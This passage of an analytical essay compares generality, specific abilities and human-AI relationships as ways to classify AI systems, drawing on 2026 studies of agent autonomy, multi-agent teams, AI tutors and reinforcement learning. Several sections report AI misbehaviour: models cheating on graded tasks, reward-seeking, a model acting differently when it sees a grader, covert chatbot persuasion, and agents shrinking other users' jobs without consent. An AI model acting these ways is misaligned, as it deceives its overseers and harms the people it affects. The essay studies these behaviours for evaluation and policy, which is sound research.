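Another way to classify a system is by how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

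The experienced users still paid some attention. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that people approve each step at first and later let the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand went from just under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in about three months, ending in January 2026. The increase was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. This supports Morris and colleagues' claim that a system's ability doesn't determine its level of autonomy, since users seem to have given the agent more freedom as they came to trust it.

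Anthropic also studied about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. These figures are rough because Claude itself classified the actions, almost half of them were in software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't see whether someone checked the results later.

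Asking a person for approval doesn't guarantee that they exercise any control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to act. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

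The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Even so, one would expect this decline within a session if people stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues had raised the same concern about "rubber stamping" by approvers.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A person who reviews one plan may therefore have more influence than one who approves a hundred separate commands. A scale that counts how often an agent asks for permission would wrongly rate the second person as more influential.

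In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks too many, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic changed many people's role by changing a default setting, so the figures from early 2026 may already understate how much autonomy the agent has.

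### What the scales leave out

The automated check has no clear place on any of these scales, because it does the approver's job but isn't the user. Feng and colleagues allow an AI to be a user, since they define the user as whoever makes the original request. For example, a person might ask an AI travel assistant to arrange a trip, and the assistant might ask a separate booking agent to reserve the flights. The booking agent requests approval before it pays, and the travel assistant gives it. The booking agent is at level 4 and has an approver, but no person has approved anything. A label for the booking agent would have to include whether its approver is human.

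Other relationships between AIs involve no user. Two purchasing agents that bid against each other for the same goods can push up the price, although neither works for the other. Describing each agent's relationship with its owner would not reveal this. Mossbridge's scheme does include whether AIs learn from each other, but it doesn't cover competition between them either.

The scales also have no role for people who are affected by a system but don't use it. One system in Aiken's study recommends whether to grant a loan, and the user is the lender's employee who makes the decision. The system's autonomy rating is therefore the same whether or not the applicant can see the reasons and appeal. Ratings of impact or efficacy can record how much is at stake for the applicant, but not whether the applicant has any say in the decision.

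Finally, a user's role can change within an hour. Someone may edit a plan with an agent, approve its first few actions and then leave it alone. An experienced Claude Code user who approves nothing in advance but often interrupts is hard to place among Feng and colleagues' roles. An approver gives permission beforehand, and an observer can only switch the agent off. A scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, fits this user better. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe its four levels:

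- The system makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them.
- The system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves.
- The system acts unless a person steps in.
- The system acts without any human involvement.

Lassiter and Bent also cite research in which some users were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. A label should therefore describe what the user is able to do, and usage data can show how people use the system in practice. For the coding agent, a company could record that an engineer must approve every change and how many changes engineers reject.

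### Classifying a model before its release

A more basic objection is that a system's role depends on how it is deployed, and a new model hasn't been deployed yet. Its developer still has to decide whether to release it, which safeguards to add and whom to warn. The developer can test what the model can do, but can't know whether customers will use it to draft letters or let it spend money unsupervised. Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and breadth avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on deployment.

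This is a good reason not to rely on roles alone, but people can record both roles and abilities. Before release, the developer could report what the model can do, including how broad its abilities are. Each company that builds a product with the model would then record the user's role, the agent's tools and who can stop the agent. The EU's AI Act already divides duties in a similar way, with some for developers of general-purpose models and others for particular uses, such as hiring.

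Feng and colleagues suggest how the second record might work. An agent's developer would submit the finished agent to an independent body, with evidence that it doesn't exceed a certain level of autonomy. After running its own tests, the body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after giving the agent access to a database, for example.

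Inspectors can do some of this checking without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that connects a model to its tools and controls how it runs, which is cheaper and less risky than watching the agent work. For the purchasing agent, an inspector could look for a spending limit or a step that waits for approval. Feng and colleagues consider this a useful preliminary check but point out that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact in practice. The code would be the same whether the engineer studies each line or approves every change without reading it.

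Certificates work only if developers apply for them. Someone who downloads a model and builds an unattended agent at home may never apply for one. For models that anyone can download, the record of abilities may therefore be the only record available before the agent starts work.

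## Which yardstick tells more about benefit and harm?

A record of a model's abilities, or of the role it leaves to people, is useful if it helps predict what the system will do. The best way to compare yardsticks would be to change one property of a system, such as who is responsible for its work, while keeping its breadth and skills the same. Researchers have come closest to this with groups of AI agents, because they can give the same model the same job and change how the agents divide the work.

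### One agent or a team of nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked an AI agent to write software that reads the records of 100 simulated intensive-care patients and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 patients. Meeting the 95% target means treating at least 27, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agent had to choose between safety and cost.

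The researchers then gave the same job to nine copies of the model, one as manager and eight as programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

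In a second job, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview lost the least, at 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. So neither a model's overall capability nor its result on the other job predicted how much less safely it would act in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agents' software caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' software, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three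 behaviours. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not control which runs included a test, and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a "safety lead", a programmer responsible for the whole system who could change anyone's code. Comparing teams with and without this remedy involves fewer confounding differences than comparing a team with a single agent, because both teams had nine copies of the same model. Moving from one agent to nine also changes the total computing used and how much of the job each agent sees.

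### One agent for everyone or one each

The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals. But people increasingly have their own agents, which interact with other people's agents when they share a calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models.

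In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the agents had to move other patients' appointments. The table shows how well separate agents did when they could message each other, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

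| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared program | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. When one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

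Both arrangements used the same model and handled the same requests, but the single agent saw every request, while each separate agent started with only its own user's. In the clinic, separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents did 36 points worse than a single agent when patients gave their details over several calls, but only 4 points worse when patients gave them all at once. With Opus 5, the corresponding gaps were 14 and 12 points. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed to book a patient in time after several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts. Missing information therefore seems to explain most of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for Opus 5.

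In the shared-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader that ranked the jobs by value improved results a great deal, and teams of four and eight with such a leader did better than the single agent. At the clinic, the score of Opus 5's separate agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3% after the researchers told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent had scored 84.3% without those instructions. "One agent each" is therefore too broad a category to predict the result without details of who sets priorities and what the agents are told to do.

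Models also behaved differently in the same relationship. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group. Whether the interference counts as a benefit or a harm depends on whether one considers the group or the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

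Communication doesn't always solve these problems. Opus 5's separate agents achieved 81.0% at the clinic when they could read shared patient notes but not message each other, against 69.5% when they could also send messages. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to choose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two. Choosing the larger service could make sense for each agent, but if all nine did so in response to the same good news about it, they could complete only six jobs, compared with eight if they split up. If each agent had independently chosen the larger service with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

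### Hidden and open persuasion

Changing only the relationship between an AI and a person is harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

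Eight weeks of access to the chatbot persuaded people no more than one conversation did, which might surprise someone who knew only how persuasive the chatbot could be. How people encountered the arguments evidently mattered a great deal. But the experiment doesn't show that secrecy made the difference, because the hidden arguments appeared only when the topic came up, whereas the open conversation was an explicit attempt to persuade. To isolate secrecy, researchers would have to show people the same arguments equally often and tell only half of them that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

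The result also covers only one policy. A covert influence of 1 point could still matter in a close vote if a company applied it to millions of people. Users who discuss a subject every day would also hear more of the arguments.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Education seems a good place to test whether an AI's role matters more than its abilities. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

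| Trial | How pupils got the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without an AI tutor |
| US university | Access to a tutor in courses taught by 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

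A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move an average student to about the 36th. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates the gain there with more than a year of typical progress, though stronger pupils gained most.

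*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so its abilities could hardly have made much difference. But the trials together don't show that tutors work when teachers lead and fail when students use them alone. The trials used different products with pupils of different ages in different countries. They also measured different outcomes; the university study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked at final grades. Each trial is good evidence about its own programme, but none shows what would have happened if the same pupils had used the same tutor in another way.

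Even so, ranking the underlying models by breadth would have predicted these results poorly. A school choosing an AI tutor would learn more from a trial with similar pupils, in which teachers use the product as the school's own teachers would.

### Does varied training make models seek reward?

The best reason to expect breadth itself to predict harm comes from reinforcement learning, where a grader (which may be a program or another model) assigns rewards. A model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both can produce the same behavior until the grader rewards the wrong thing.

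Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 practice attempts. If they are all in one game, the model can practise a trick for that game 1,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 games, the model gets only ten attempts at each game's trick, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all 1,000. Varied training therefore favours this general habit if what the model learns about it in one game carries over to the others.

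An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, reaches the same conclusion with a simplified model. Its stated assumptions are that reward-seeking gives better results on average than task-specific skills and transfers between environments at least as well. The post also assumes that a model which gets better at a task without thinking about the grader gets no better at it when it does think about the grader, an assumption the post describes as unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour useful general skills as well.

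Good evidence for that benefit comes from *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), which compared training on 20,000 problems of one kind with training on 20,000 split evenly among four kinds. The varied training produced significantly better results on tests outside the area of training.

Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training in honesty, fairness and similar traits to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating in other areas. So the effect of training depends on which behaviour is rewarded, not just on how varied the tasks are.

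A trait can spread through training without helping the model succeed. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 of 100 attempts, and 15 of those succeed, compared with 35 of the other 80. If training copies only the 50 successes, the share with flattery rises from 20% to 30%, even if the flattery did not contribute to the successes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this effect in a small simulated system. The simulation kept the same reward rule throughout and varied only how common the trait was at first and how closely it was associated with good actions. A trait that was absent at the start could not spread.

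Evidence from real models is more limited. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. However, their additional training wasn't necessarily more varied, so the study doesn't test the prediction about breadth. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and found none.

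General-purpose models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios where they could get a good score without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Knowing that a model is general-purpose therefore doesn't help a buyer predict where in that range it will fall. Since the developers used different data and methods, the figures can't show what caused the differences.

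Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two other experiments that complicate matters further. In 2025, researchers trained a model in the narrow bad habit of writing insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In 2026, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed exercises it could find. That version cheated at graded tasks, but in ordinary conversations it still refused to help with terrorism or to "go rogue". It did these things only when the researchers told it that someone would grade it and made the grader clearly visible.

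In the Anthropic experiment, the model stayed the same while the apparent relationship changed, so neither its breadth nor its skills could explain why it refused in one conversation and complied in the other. But only a model with a particular training history reacted this way, so knowing that a grader is present isn't enough to predict the behaviour.

### Dangerous without being general

An AI system can do great damage with very few abilities. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology. Large-scale cyber attacks likewise require skill with computers but not general ability. If AI continues to progress unevenly, the first disasters could come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

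A missing ability is therefore reassuring only if the harm depends on it. In 2023, an amateur Go player beat a leading Go program by exploiting a blind spot that most people would have noticed. The program could still defeat almost anyone who didn't know the trick. Similarly, a program might find security flaws in thousands of networks without being able to hold a conversation, and its low score for generality would not show how dangerous it was.

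Breadth can still make misuse easier. Someone using a narrow biology model needs to know what to ask and what to do with the answer. A general model might help a less knowledgeable person plan, find information and correct mistakes. So even when the danger comes from one specific ability, a system's breadth can affect how many people can use that ability. The danger also depends on the system's relationships with people, including who has access to it.

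Transformer accepts that some risks, including loss of control, depend on AGI. This is plausible for an AI that has to outwit people in many different situations for a long time. It is less certain for more limited losses of control, since an agent that copies itself across computers may need little beyond programming skill and the freedom to act. Several narrow agents working together might also supply the skills that each one lacks, as with patchwork AGI.

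### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI companies' safety rules mostly follow this reasoning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "high" level in any of them, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at the "critical" level it must also have them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for particular dangers, and Anthropic's 2025 policy had separate thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research.

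None of these frameworks sets its thresholds by a total score for generality. One practical reason is that different risks need different safeguards. A company can block certain questions about biology if it is worried about biological weapons, but it has to protect the model itself if it is worried about theft. A company that knew only that its model had gone from 57% to 70% on a test of general intelligence wouldn't know which safeguard to use.

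A list of dangerous abilities can also leave something out. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. A general measure could serve as a warning, because if a new model is much better at almost everything, testers have reason to look for dangers that are not yet on the list. The EU's category of general-purpose AI works partly this way.

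Proposals for new laws also refer to particular abilities. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Amodei wants mandatory tests for biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. It argues that such rules would favour Anthropic, but that objection is about who would run the tests and would apply equally to a test of generality.

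Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists. Regulators could then act without first settling whether a system is superintelligent. But a trait can be much more common than the danger it is supposed to signal. An article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), makes that complaint in its title.

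In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This depends on a specific ability, but also on whether one AI system is used to build another. A model that could design its successor would break the ban only if someone let it. Inspectors would therefore have to check both what a company's models can do and how the company uses them.

### What each yardstick predicts

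The three yardsticks are useful for different predictions. The table gives the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

| Question | Generality | Specific ability | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the system help someone carry out a cyber attack? | Affects how much expertise the person needs | Usually the best guide | Shows who has access |
| Will a group of agents notice that its work is unsafe? | Poor guide among the models tested | Limits what the group can notice | Shows whether anyone is responsible |
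| Will pupils learn from a tutor? | Poor guide | Necessary but not sufficient | Probably important, but not yet isolated |
| Will a model try to please its grader? | Possibly, through varied training | Little evidence | Can trigger the behaviour in some models |
| Can the system handle a problem nobody expected? | Probably the best guide, if it measures adaptability | Useful only for similar problems | Shows who can step in |

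The evidence on relationships looks stronger than the evidence on generality partly because of which systems researchers chose to study. Srinivasan and colleagues compared very different arrangements of agents, but all five of their models were general. Experiments that use only general models can't show how much generality matters. Similarly, height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professionals score most because nearly all of them are tall.

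The studies of AI teams are also limited as evidence for relational classification. A safety lead helped because it had both the authority and the skill to repair other agents' code. A model that can't recognise a dangerous program won't help much in that role. The same arrangement also had very different effects on different models, so a regulator who knew only the arrangement would often misjudge its effect.

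### An experiment to separate them

A better experiment would vary generality, specific ability and relationship independently. The sepsis task would suit such an experiment because researchers can measure both benefit and harm without endangering anyone.

Researchers could start with a broad model and make a narrow version that can write medical software but do little else. They would train both until they were equally good at that job, and keep earlier, less skilled versions of each. Then they would run every version as nine agents with a safety lead and as nine agents without one. All the teams would have the same tools, information and computing budget.

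There would be eight combinations. The table gives invented results, as the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished software catches.

| Model | With a safety lead | Without a safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, more skilled | 90 | 50 |
| Narrow, more skilled | 88 | 52 |
| Broad, less skilled | 70 | 40 |
| Narrow, less skilled | 68 | 38 |

Averaged over the other two factors, a safety lead adds 34 points, greater skill adds 16 and breadth adds 1, so someone choosing a system for this job could practically ignore its breadth. But they would need to know both the model's skill and whether the team has a safety lead, because skill adds 20 points in teams with a lead and only 12 in teams without one.

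The researchers should then repeat the test with an unexpected change, such as records from a hospital that uses different units and abbreviations. If the broad models did much better than the narrow ones, generality would be a good yardstick for how well a model copes with surprises, even though it made almost no difference to the familiar task. Without this second test, the experiment would not assess generality fairly, since adaptability is one of the main reasons people want it.

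Making the narrow version would be the hardest part. A filter that rejects all other requests would reduce the range of tasks on offer, but the model behind it would keep its broad knowledge. A model trained only on medical software would have narrow knowledge too, but it might never match the broad model's skill. Researchers could include both. If the filtered model coped well with the unfamiliar records and the narrowly trained one did not, the advantage would come from broad learning rather than from offering many services.

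The number of runs needed can be manageable. Suppose researchers want to know whether one of the three factors halves the rate of a dangerous mistake, from 8% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop by the usual statistical standard, they need about 550 runs on each side of the comparison. Because every run in this design counts towards all three comparisons, about 1,100 runs in total would be enough to test each factor's average effect. Finding out whether the factors strengthen or weaken each other would take considerably more runs.
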